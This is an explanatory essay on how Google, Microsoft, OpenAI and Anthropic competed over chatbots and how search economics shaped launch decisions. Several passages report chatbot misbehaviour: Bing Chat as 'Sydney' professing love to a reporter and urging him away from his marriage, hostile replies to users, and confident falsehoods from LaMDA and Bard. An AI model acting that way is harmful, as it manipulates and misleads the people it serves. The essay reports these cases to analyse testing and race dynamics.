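# Competition among large technology firms over generative AI, and how search companies respond to chatbots

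## How search makes money and why a chatbot threatens it

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or computer code. It reached a mass audience in November 2022, when the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions in conversation. The largest technology companies have competed over such products ever since. Several are incumbents, meaning established companies whose existing business a new technology could damage. Google had the clearest reason to worry, because most of its income came from advertisements on search results pages, and people have less reason to search when a program answers their questions directly. Google and its rivals had to decide how soon to release products that might reduce their own sales, and how much to test them first.

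### The search business

Search engines sell places on the results page by auction, and they run a new auction each time somebody enters a query. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) describes the usual design. Each advertiser states the most it will pay for a click on its link. The highest bidder gets the top place, the next highest gets the place below, and each pays, per click, the bid of the advertiser ranked just beneath it. Suppose three advertisers bid $10, $4 and $2 for two places, and the upper place draws 200 clicks an hour while the lower draws 100. The first advertiser pays $4 a click, or $800 an hour. The second pays $2 a click, or $200 an hour. The third gets no place and pays nothing.

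Google also weighs quality. In the version of the auction that Edelman and colleagues describe, it multiplies each bid by a score based partly on how often people click the advertisement. A $3 bid with a score of 2 therefore beats a $5 bid with a score of 1, and the winner pays just over $2.50. Google's guide for advertisers now lists six factors, including the searcher's location and device and a minimum quality that an advertisement must meet to appear.

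Under this design, some queries earn far more than others. A travel agent will bid on the word "Hawaii" because some of the people who click will book a holiday. Hardly anyone will bid on a question about the boiling point of water, and a search engine earns nothing from a search if it shows no advertisement or if nobody clicks on the one it shows. Most of the money therefore comes from commercial queries, those typed by people who may be about to buy something. The usual measure, revenue per query (advertising income divided by the number of searches), averages a few lucrative searches with many that earn little or nothing.

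Search income also depends on where people start their searches. For more than a decade, Google paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers billions of dollars to make it the default search engine on devices and browsers, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the government's antitrust case. Such a default is valuable mostly because it brings queries from people who never chose Google. Those queries bring advertising income and data on what people search for and click, which Google uses to improve its results. In *Do Large Language Models Threaten Google?*, a letter written soon after ChatGPT's release, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng added that a company that earns more from each visitor than its competitors do can afford to pay more for traffic. But someone who opens a chatbot's own app or website bypasses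 the default that Google paid for.

### What a chatbot changes

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict the next token, a short word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. It writes whole answers by repeating this prediction. Most of these models use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, so Google helped create the technology that came to threaten its search business. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a product that uses a large language model to answer in conversation.

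An ordinary search engine looks up pages in an index it has already built, ranks them, and leaves the reading to the user. Search engines and chatbots partly overlap in what they do, and several witnesses before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described the two as a Venn diagram. People ask factual questions of both, but they also turn to chatbots for code, brainstorming or homework help, which a page of links never did well.

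AI search is a hybrid in which a system retrieves web pages and a language model writes an answer from them. Ng used rough sizes to explain why retrieval matters. GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, needed about 350 gigabytes to store its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Wikipedia takes up about 150 gigabytes. By some estimates the internet holds 5 billion gigabytes, so no model can store all of it, and a model that answers from memory alone may confidently make things up. Google has since built two forms of AI search. AI Overviews are generated summaries above the ordinary results, and AI Mode is conversational, with a generated answer in place of the page of links.

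Ng asked where the advertisements would go if a search engine answered a query with a piece of text. A paragraph of prose has fewer obvious places for advertisements than a page of results. And since advertisers pay by the click, a reader who already has the answer and clicks on nothing brings in no money, however many advertisements surround the text. A company may solve the first problem by putting advertisements inside or beside the answer. The second is harder to solve, although someone who wants to buy shoes must still click somewhere to buy them. The court saw some evidence that features like AI Overviews reduce clicks on unpaid links, but websites pay Google nothing for those clicks, so that loss falls first on the websites.

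A generated answer also costs more to produce. A search engine does much of its work before the query arrives, but a language model must run a calculation over a very large number of parameters for every token it writes, and a long answer has hundreds of tokens. AI search adds this cost to that of the search itself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called ChatGPT's running costs "eye-watering" in its first week (Carpenter, 2022, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?*). ChatGPT was then free and had no advertisements, while Google's search and related properties had brought in $149 billion the year before.

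### Why an incumbent may wait, and why it may not

Long before chatbots, Arrow (1962) studied this predicament in *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, comparing what an invention is worth to a monopolist with what it is worth to an inventor who sells to a competitive industry. If the monopolist earns P now and would earn P′ with the invention, it gains only P′ − P. The other inventor has no monopoly profit to lose, and can collect all of P′ if the invention makes the old method worthless. Arrow showed that the monopolist gains less than the other inventor from smaller improvements too, and called its existing power "a strong disincentive to further innovation". The economist Jean Tirole later named this the replacement effect, because the monopolist's new profits partly replace its old ones.

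The argument depends on Arrow's strict assumption that only the monopolist can invent. Arrow wrote that a monopoly which newcomers can attack with their own innovations is closer to competition. Google's position in search after November 2022 looks more like this second case.

In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery modeled what happens when a newcomer can invent as well. In their model, which Gilbert (2006) sets out in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a monopolist and a challenger bid for a patent on a new technology. The monopolist keeps its monopoly profit if it wins and becomes one of two competitors if it loses, so it should bid no more than the difference between its profits in those two cases. The challenger should bid no more than it would earn as the other competitor. Two competing firms usually earn less in total than one monopolist does, so the monopolist would lose more from entry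 than the challenger would gain, and can outbid it.

That reply holds only if the highest bidder is nearly certain to win and the patent closes every other way into the market. Language models met neither condition. Google had published the transformer, other companies were building on it, and no amount of research spending by Google could have kept them out. Gilbert also describes later work by Jennifer Reinganum, who treated the outcome of research as uncertain and found that the replacement effect returns. When the invention makes the old product obsolete, the incumbent invests less than the challenger. Gilbert notes, however, that the incumbent may invest more than twice as much as the challenger if the old product remains a close substitute for the new one.

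Much therefore depends on whether chatbots make search obsolete or only compete with it. In September 2025 the court found that they were not yet close to replacing search engines. Arrow was also writing about innovations that make production cheaper, whereas a chatbot is a new product. *Product Innovation Incentives*, a theoretical comparison of monopoly and competition, shows that a new product can be worth more to the monopolist than to a rival, because a firm that owns both products can offer each to the customers it suits. Google could, for example, keep the page of links and advertisements for people shopping for a mattress and write answers for people asking about the French Revolution.

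Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, explained delay more in terms of how managers make decisions. Bower and Christensen (1995) observed that managers judge a new technology by asking whether their customers want it, how big the market will be and whether the investment will pay. Those are sensible questions, but a product that is at first crude and unprofitable fails all of them. Christensen's 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma* concluded that good managers risk ignoring a dangerous rival by doing their jobs well. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, recounts this argument and notes that researchers have seldom tested the theory. The theory fits search a little awkwardly because advertisers pay for the service, while the people who search use it for free. A generated answer could please users while giving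 advertisers less to buy.

Evidence from another industry suggests that the incentive to delay can be strong. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2013) studied makers of hard disk drives from 1981 to 1998. Established firms had strong reasons to move first to new kinds of drive and had lower costs than new firms, but they moved later. Cannibalisation, the loss of a firm's existing sales to its own new product, explained at least 51% of the gap in timing. That figure comes from a draft of the study that Igami published in 2017, and it rests on a fitted model of a hardware business, so it cannot be applied to search. The study does show that a firm can anticipate a rival, have the means to respond, and still find waiting profitable for a while.

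### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. A search company earns 100 from 100 queries. If it launches a product that writes answers, 40 of the queries will move to it, and each generated answer will earn 60% as much as a page of results. The other 60 queries will still earn 60 and the 40 that move will earn 24, so revenue will fall by 16 to 84.

If no rival exists, the company should wait, which is Arrow's point. If rivals will take customers from a company that waits, the company must compare the two losses, as Gilbert and Newbery's monopolist does. Launching pays once waiting would lose more than 16% of revenue. A start-up with no search business faces no such threshold, since every query it wins is new income. Small changes in the assumptions move the answer a long way:

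| Change to the example | Left after launch | Launching pays if waiting would lose more than |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 84 | 16% |
| A generated answer earns 80% as much as a page of results | 92 | 8% |
| A generated answer earns 110% as much | 104 | Nothing; launching pays even without a rival |
| The product attracts 10 extra queries, each earning 0.6 | 90 | 10% |
| The 40 queries that move had earned only 10 of the original 100 | 96 | 4% |
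| Each generated answer costs 0.1 more to produce | 80 | 20% |

The fifth row may matter most in practice. If people take their factual questions to the chatbot but keep using search for shopping, the company can lose a large share of its queries but little of its money. At 0.6 per extra query, it would need about 27 more queries for every 100 to recover the whole 16. Google's head of search, Elizabeth Reid, testified that queries in the United States had risen by 1.5% to 2% since AI Overviews arrived. That is far short of 27%, but an AI Overview keeps the rest of the results page, including the advertisements, and may cost much less per query than the example assumes.

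The example also assumes that launching keeps every customer. If the company launches and still loses 5% of its revenue to rivals, it is left with about 80, so waiting would have to lose it more than 20% of its revenue for the launch to be worthwhile. The example doesn't cover when to act, either. In *Disruptive Timing*, a theoretical model of an entrant and an incumbent, the entrant's choice of when to enter can delay or deter the incumbent's response.

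The loss from waiting is the hardest number to estimate. A low estimate is reasonable before any rival has a popular product, and in the first week of December 2022 Carpenter could still write that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had little to gain from rushing out products that might damage trust or cannibalise revenue. ChatGPT gave Google's managers a reason to raise their estimate of that loss, although it did not increase what a generated answer earned.

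### What a fast launch can cost

A search company deciding whether to launch a chatbot also has to consider its reputation. A chatbot can state falsehoods fluently, and the company puts its name to the answers. A list of links mostly avoids this problem because users judge the sources themselves. Carpenter quoted the AI researcher Delip Rao as saying, "Search satisfaction is a reputation business." In the example, a one-in-ten chance of an embarrassing error that loses 30 in business adds 3 to the expected cost of launching and raises the threshold from 16% to 19%. An unknown start-up would lose less from the same error because it has less reputation to damage.

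Other harms fall largely on people outside the company. Users may use a model to commit fraud or write malicious software, and a model may have dangerous abilities that its developer never tested for. These risks are most serious with a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Many developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers they test for and the safeguards they require before release. A system card, which some firms call a model card, is the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model. In a staged release, the developer gives a model to a small group of users before releasing it to the public, to find faults while they can affect only a few people.

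All of this takes time, and a company that fears losing customers each week will see that time as a disadvantage. The term "race dynamics" refers to the pressure on each developer to move faster or test less because others may get ahead, and economists have built formal models of it. A company deciding purely on its own revenue would consider harm to outsiders only to the extent that it expected the harm to lead to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers.

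## Chatbots held back, then Google's alarm (2020–2022)

Google had a working chatbot almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube, began it as a side project, and Google researchers publicly described it in January 2020 as Meena. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, gave it 2.6 billion parameters and trained it on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. They then asked human judges whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to what the other person had said. They added the second question because a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time. That program scored zero for being specific, so its average was 35%. Meena averaged 79%, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best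 earlier chatbots in the comparison. Judges marked down replies that looked false, but they relied on common sense, so a plausible falsehood could pass.

Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the transformer, later joined the project, and the team renamed it LaMDA. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) described a version with 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. This time the researchers measured truthfulness more directly. Among replies that made claims about the outside world, their "groundedness" score was the share that authoritative sources supported.

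In one of their examples, a conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the basic model wrote that she had inspired the painter Miró. But Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, before Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. To catch such errors, the team trained LaMDA to write search queries about its own draft, read the results and revise. The revised reply left out Miró and mentioned Gascoigne's practice of Japanese flower arrangement instead. So Google already had an early form of AI search. With this method LaMDA reached 73.2% groundedness, far below people with search tools. More than a quarter of its factual replies lacked support from known sources.

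The researchers also found that making the model larger did little to improve safety. Training it on ratings from crowdworkers, some of whom had deliberately tried to provoke bad replies, did help. LaMDA learned to predict those ratings and discard its own candidate replies when they scored too low, but it still fell below the human level on safety.

### Why Google kept its chatbots back

Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, from March 2023, gives the most detailed account of Google's decisions, drawing largely on people who worked at the company. Meena's team wanted at least a limited release, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, an earlier language model that went first to researchers. Google's leaders refused. De Freitas and Shazeer then asked the company to let outside researchers use the chatbot, to build it into the voice-operated Google Assistant,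 and to offer a public demonstration. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives would not approve the demonstration. Instead, in May 2021, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented two prerecorded conversations on stage, in which LaMDA answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane.

Later that year Pichai asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay at Google but did not promise to release their work. They left anyway and founded a chatbot company, Character Technologies. Shazeer said afterwards, "We'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup."

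At the time, Google's leaders cited safety and bias as their reasons for holding back Meena. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the chatbot until 2020, said they turned it down because it did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Pichai had announced those principles in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for identifying drone targets. Google also said publicly that it would not offer a demonstration until it had vetted Meena for safety and bias, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world*.

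Some Google employees who worried about Meena had in mind Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within hours, Tay was posting racist and misogynistic abuse. Users had goaded it into expressing support for Adolf Hitler, among other things, and Microsoft had to withdraw it.

Accuracy was also a problem, as LaMDA's test results show. People who used tools built on LaMDA told Fox Business that the tools sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist.

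The evidence on reputation comes mostly from two public disputes. In late 2020, Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, said Google had fired her after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA and complained to colleagues about it. Google denied firing her and called the research insufficiently rigorous. In 2022, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, published conversations with LaMDA and claimed that it was sentient. Google rejected the claim and fired him. Lemoine has since said that Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022, but dropped the idea when his conclusions began to cause controversy inside the company. He is the only source for that account, but current and former employees also said such episodes had made executives wary of what a public demonstration might do to Google's reputation and its search advertising.

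Fear that a chatbot would cut into search advertising is harder to document. Nico Grant and Cade Metz of The New York Times wrote in December 2022 that its advertising business might make Google reluctant to replace search with a chatbot. They quoted Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee, as saying that the company "has a business model issue". But Awadallah was by then an outsider running a start-up that was building similar technology. In the refusals that former employees have recounted, executives did not mention lost advertising, although they could have had that motive without saying so.

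The proposals that Google turned down also fit this explanation badly. Letting a few academics try a chatbot would have cost Google almost no advertising income. A better Assistant probably wouldn't have cost it much either, since people mainly used Assistant for things like weather forecasts and appointments. The replacement effect would explain reluctance to change the results page, but these proposals were much smaller steps.

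Reputation was probably Google's main reason for holding back its chatbots. It explains why the company refused even limited releases, and why, if Lemoine is right, an argument about sentience could stop a launch even though it had no bearing on how often LaMDA was wrong. Safety, bias and accuracy mattered partly because a failure in any of them would publicly embarrass the company. Revenue mattered indirectly, because search depends on users' trust.

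In November 2022, Meta, the owner of Facebook, released Galactica, a language model for scientists. The paper *Galactica* (2022) presents its carefully chosen scientific texts as an advantage over the unfiltered web pages that other developers used. The model did well in tests, solving 20.4% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark, against 8.8% for PaLM, a Google model more than four times its size. But users soon found that it would write false scientific text in an authoritative style, and Meta withdrew the public version after three days. This happened too late to have influenced Google's earlier refusals.

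### Anthropic waits and OpenAI launches

Anthropic, a start-up that former OpenAI employees founded in early 2021, also held back a chatbot. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of launching it publicly, according to the company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic*, a TIME profile, that chief executive Dario Amodei feared a release would set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Anthropic had about 50 employees at the time and no search business to protect, so concerns about losing search revenue or damaging an established brand cannot explain its delay.

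In mid-November 2022, by contrast, an OpenAI executive told staff to release a free chatbot in two weeks, according to a New York Times column by Kevin Roose that Picciano (2023) reprinted in full in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* OpenAI had spent the year preparing GPT-4, a much stronger model, and planned to release it in early 2023 together with some chatbots. Some of the company's leaders worried that rivals might upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was out. They also thought that releasing an older model would bring in feedback they could use to improve the new one. Employees updated an unreleased chatbot built on an improved version of GPT-3, and OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public thirteen days later, on November 30, 2022.

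Roose relied on anonymous sources with knowledge of OpenAI's inner workings, and the company declined to comment. If they were right, fear of competitors changed the date of ChatGPT's launch. It is less clear that this fear shortened any safety tests. Roose did not report that OpenAI skipped any, and the company held back GPT-4, its more capable model. OpenAI did set looser limits on ChatGPT than on DALL-E 2, its image generator, and let the chatbot say more about politics, sex and religion. But Roose gave the reason as Altman and other executives finding the earlier safeguards heavy-handed, not competition.

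Few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to become so popular. Some employees thought a chatbot with a two-year-old model would bore people, and they had seen an earlier Meta chatbot, BlenderBot, flop. More than a million people tried ChatGPT in its first six days, and demand was so heavy that OpenAI stopped taking new sign-ups, as Carpenter reported. By early February 2023 it had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day, according to two of Roose's sources. A figure of 100 million users also circulated widely, but the programmer Simon Willison trusted it less because it came from SimilarWeb, which estimates traffic partly from browser extensions (Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*). Each conversation cost OpenAI a few cents in computing, which Roose thought probably came to millions of dollars a week.

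### Restraint as a signal

Anthropic's decision became an example in an argument about how companies can show that they mean what they say about safety. In October 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions*, by Helen Toner and several colleagues. The paper defined a costly signal as a statement or action that will harm the sender if it fails to keep its word. Because any company can promise to be careful, observers have more reason to believe one that gives up something a careless company would have kept.

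The paper describes four ways to make a signal costly. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models. It can sink costs at the start, for example in testing facilities. It can accept "installment costs", which it pays over time, or "reducible costs", which it pays at once but may later recover. Toner and her co-authors classed Claude's delay as an installment cost because Anthropic would keep losing income that an early launch could have brought. They praised the company for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off elsewhere.

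A company's restraint can reassure rivals only if they learn of it in time. Anthropic published its explanation for holding Claude back in March 2023, when it was already beginning to offer Claude to customers. That was too late to reassure OpenAI's leaders the previous November. Secrecy may even encourage a race, because a company that suspects a rival has a good chatbot has reason to launch first unless it also knows that the rival intends to wait. Roose did not name the competitors that worried OpenAI, but Google and Anthropic both had chatbots at the time and had chosen not to release them. Outsiders might also have trouble telling whether a company was holding back by choice or simply had an unfinished product or too little computing power.

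Once ChatGPT was out, waiting could no longer prevent a race. Anthropic said it had started deploying Claude because the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. In February 2026, Amodei said of the delay that "probably the world gained a few months", NDTV reported. He was guessing about the effect of his own decision, but the estimate roughly fits the timeline, since Perrigo placed the decision to wait about three months before ChatGPT's launch. Amodei also thought Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

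Anthropic's reputation did improve among people who worked on AI safety. Perrigo found that many of them came to see Amodei as more credible than others who gave similar warnings, and took the delay as evidence that the company put safety ahead of money. So the signal had some of the effect Toner and her colleagues had in mind, but on people who had no control over when OpenAI or Google launched. The paper also had consequences at OpenAI, because Toner sat on its board. By her account, reported in Fortune (2024), her conflict with Altman came to a head after she published it. The following month, she and three other directors dismissed him, though she said they did so because they had lost trust in him over a period of years.

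### Google's code red

Google's managers responded to ChatGPT with a "code red", an order to put other work aside and respond to the threat. Grant and Metz reported the details in December 2022 from a memo and an audio recording. One executive called the effort make or break for Google's future. Pichai took part in a series of meetings on AI strategy and redirected the work of many groups. Google moved people from research, Trust and Safety (the department that deals with harmful content and abuse) and other departments to help develop and release new AI products by a conference it expected to hold in May 2023. Managers also asked employees for image-generation tools to compete with DALL-E.

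SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) gives further details of the same report. Google was working on a cloud service that would use LaMDA's technology for simple customer support. It was also considering releasing early prototypes, held to lower trust and safety standards than usual, to a limited number of users with a warning that they might produce false or offensive statements. This was a form of staged release, much like what Meena's team had asked for in 2020. Grant and Metz's sources connected the change of plan directly to ChatGPT, so their report is better evidence of race dynamics than two launches close together would be.

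Google still said that it had to be more thoughtful than smaller start-ups about releasing AI. In February 2023 Pichai reminded employees by email that some of Google's most successful products had not been first to market and had earned users' trust over time.

Pichai gave a similar explanation at a Salesforce conference in 2025, saying that Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). Lemoine's account of a release planned for May 2022 gives this some support, and Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, has said that the company had internal demonstrations of search with generated answers from early that year. However, Google had been turning down requests for a release since 2020, and in 2021 Pichai would not promise one even to keep De Freitas and Shazeer.

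Pichai also said that the chatbot still had many problems, and that Google had not brought it to a level where "people would've been okay with Google putting out that product". Those problems remained in the winter of 2022, but Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023. It explained that it often reassesses its conditions for release and wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

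## The hurried launches of Bing Chat and Bard (2023)

By January 2023, ChatGPT was putting pressure on companies besides Google. Meta employees were sharing memos that urged the company to approve AI products faster, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported, while Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its own reviews of potential harms. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, was preparing to add an OpenAI model to its search engine, Bing. Google and Microsoft presented their chatbots within a day of each other in February, and both companies soon had to explain their chatbots' mistakes.

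### Three days in February

Google went first, on Monday, February 6. Pichai (2023) announced Bard, an "experimental conversational AI service," in *An important next step on our AI journey*. Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA, which needed less computing power and so could serve more people. At first, only "trusted testers" could use it, and the public would have to wait some weeks.

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft launched a new Bing that included a chatbot, soon known as Bing Chat. Microsoft (2023) described the OpenAI model behind it as more powerful than ChatGPT. It was an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release under its own name until March. Anyone could try a few sample queries, but full access required joining a waiting list. Microsoft planned to expand access to millions of people within weeks. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly hoped to provoke Google, telling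 The Verge, "I want people to know that we made them dance" (Bove, 2023).

On Wednesday Reuters found a mistake in Google's advertisement for Bard. In the advertisement, someone asked Bard which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about, and one of its answers was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. The Very Large Telescope in Chile had actually done so in 2004, long before the Webb telescope was launched. *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (Coulter and Bensinger, 2023) reported that Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% that day and the company lost $100 billion in market value.

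The mistake probably explains only part of that loss. At an event in Paris that morning, Google also disappointed investors by giving no details of how or when it would add Bard to search. Microsoft had put its own chatbot into Bing the day before. A wrong answer about astronomy does little damage to an advertising business, but investors could take it as a sign that Google was falling behind. Gil Luria, a software analyst outside the company, blamed the mistake on Google's scramble to catch up. Google said the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, which it was starting that week with its trusted testers. It had therefore advertised Bard's answers before most of the outside testing took place.

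### Why Microsoft could afford to go first

Microsoft's interest in OpenAI began with a fear of falling behind Google. In 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates in an email that rivals' progress in AI had made him "very, very worried", according to Confino (2024). Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year and announced a further $10 billion deal in January 2023.

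Microsoft had little to lose in search. Bing handled about 3% of searches worldwide and Google about 93%, according to the analytics firm Statcounter. Nadella predicted that search's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, would "drop forever" as companies added generated answers. He was willing to accept that. Profits from search were "incremental" for Microsoft, whereas Google had to "defend it all", he said in a Financial Times interview that appeared in The Irish Times' *Microsoft targets Google’s search dominance with AI-powered Bing* (2023). Lower margins could also help Microsoft by leaving Google less money to spend on remaining the default search engine on phones and browsers.

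On the day of the launch, Microsoft's finance executives told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion a year (*New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call*, 2023). Microsoft's search business had earned $11 billion the year before, so gaining one point would increase its revenue by about 18%. Google's search and related properties had earned $149 billion in 2021, so losing a point would reduce their revenue by little more than 1%.

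The cost of generating answers was just as lopsided. Keith Weiss, an analyst on the call, noted that OpenAI had talked of a couple of cents per query and that people made 10 billion queries a day. At two cents each, answering every query would cost $73 billion a year. Google's 93% share would cost about $68 billion and Bing's 3% about $2.2 billion. If Bing gained two more points, its bill would rise to about $3.7 billion, but it would also gain about $4 billion in advertising. Google had almost no market share left to win, so it could not recover its costs this way. The difference shows why generated answers could look attractive to Microsoft and threatening to Google, though the figures are far too high as forecasts, since many queries need no generated answer and computing costs fall over time.

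Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told investors that each new user would add to gross profit even at the higher cost. Her forecast is consistent with Nadella's prediction, because a small search business can earn a lower margin on each search and still make more money if it wins enough searches. Her colleague Phil Ockenden expected users to see fewer advertisements, each worth more because the chatbot would identify what the user was trying to do. Neither executive yet had results from the new product to support these forecasts.

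### How Bing Chat worked

OpenAI had shown Microsoft its new model in the summer of 2022. In Microsoft's *Building the New Bing*, Jordi Ribas, who ran Bing's engineering, wrote that his team disagreed about how to use it. Some wanted to keep the ordinary results page and add a generated answer where it was useful. Others wanted to replace the page with a conversation. Ribas noticed that the first group usually supported their view with searches for a particular website, while the second used research tasks such as planning a trip. The team decided to offer both and let people switch between them.

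When a user sent a message, a component called the Bing Orchestrator generated search queries and ran them through Bing's index, repeating the process if necessary. The model then received the top results, the user's message, the recent conversation and a "metaprompt", a set of standing instructions from Microsoft. It used these to write an answer with links to its sources. Microsoft called the use of search results "grounding". Google had tried a similar method with LaMDA.

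Grounding reduced errors but did not eliminate them. Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing* (2023), an account of its safety work, that the model could still add claims its sources did not support. This seemed to happen more often with calculations, financial data, exact dates and prices, which people commonly look up in a search engine.

### Long conversations and the limits on them

Bing Chat's most widely reported failures came in conversations where it claimed to have feelings and desires. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose of The New York Times, the chatbot gave its name as Sydney, said it loved him and insisted that he was not happily married. When a Washington Post reporter mentioned being a journalist, it replied that it felt "betrayed and angry", according to Prakash (2023). It also told a Digital Trends reporter "I want to be human", Business Insider (2023) reported.

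In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week, Microsoft offered two explanations for the chatbot's behavior. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could become confused about which question it was answering. It also tended to copy the tone of the user's messages, though Microsoft said this took a lot of prompting and most people would never see it. Both explanations fit the way the chatbot worked, because each reply depended partly on the recent conversation. Once an exchange had become hostile or romantic, the model was continuing a hostile or romantic text. According to the same post, 71% of users gave the generated answers a thumbs-up.

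On February 17, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. In announcing the limits, the company said that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Many users asked for longer chats. On February 21 Microsoft raised the limit to six turns per conversation and said, in a post quoted by TipRanks, that it had imposed the limits because of "a handful of cases". By March 8 the limits were ten turns per conversation and 120 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session*, and on June 1 Microsoft raised them to 30 and 300.

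The waiting list worked as a staged release should, and within days Microsoft imposed a limit that partly remedied the problem. But the limit was so simple that Microsoft could have set it from the start and raised it as the company learned more.

Scott told Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Another Microsoft executive, Yusuf Mehdi, made the same argument to Axios: "You have to get it out and test it with people" (quoted in *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights). But Microsoft had already tested a version with people.

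### What Microsoft knew before the launch

Microsoft began testing a chatbot code-named Sydney in India in late 2020. On November 23, 2022, a user there, Deepa Gupta, posted some of its replies on Microsoft's support forum, including "You are irrelevant and doomed," which it wrote after Gupta threatened to report it. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not independently confirm that the replies were genuine, but they closely resembled what users in other countries saw three months later.

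Semafor reported that a second user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely, and that a customer service representative on the forum did not seem to know what product the complaints were about. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services, at first said that Sydney had run for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", but later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Scott may have been right that a laboratory would not have revealed the problem, but the people who could have fixed it did not notice when a public test revealed it.

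Microsoft did substantial testing of its own. According to its safety account, the company and OpenAI began "red teaming" GPT-4, or deliberately trying to make it misbehave, without any safeguards in late summer 2022. Microsoft later tested Bing Chat in several rounds before the preview. By April 2023 it also had an automated test in which one program played the user in many simulated conversations and GPT-4 labeled any harmful content. Microsoft checked those labels against human judgments. The new measures covered harmful content, unsupported claims and "jailbreaks" (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), none of which clearly includes a chatbot telling a married man to leave his wife.

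OpenAI had also urged Microsoft to slow down, according to a June 2023 report in The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI warned against using a version of GPT-4 that needed more training, because reducing inaccurate or bizarre replies would take time. Microsoft went ahead anyway, as TheWrap also reported in *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*, and the warning turned out to be quite accurate. But OpenAI also had a competing interest, since ChatGPT and Bing Chat would compete for the same users. Some people at Microsoft had complained the previous autumn that ChatGPT would steal attention from the new Bing.

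An earlier dispute between Microsoft and OpenAI became more widely known later. The companies had set up a joint safety board to review AI systems before release. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, learned of it informally after a directors' meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

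Microsoft first denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4 and later confirmed it. It is unclear whether Gupta was talking to GPT-4 or an earlier model. The episode is weak evidence about competition because the account doesn't include Microsoft's reason for skipping the review. It is better evidence that the board could not enforce its rules, since Microsoft ran the test without its approval and apparently faced no consequences.

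### The reviews of Bard

Google employees had also been testing Bard. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report published by Insurance Journal, draws on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. One employee called Bard "a pathological liar". Another said its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee wrote on an internal message board, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard got simple facts wrong.

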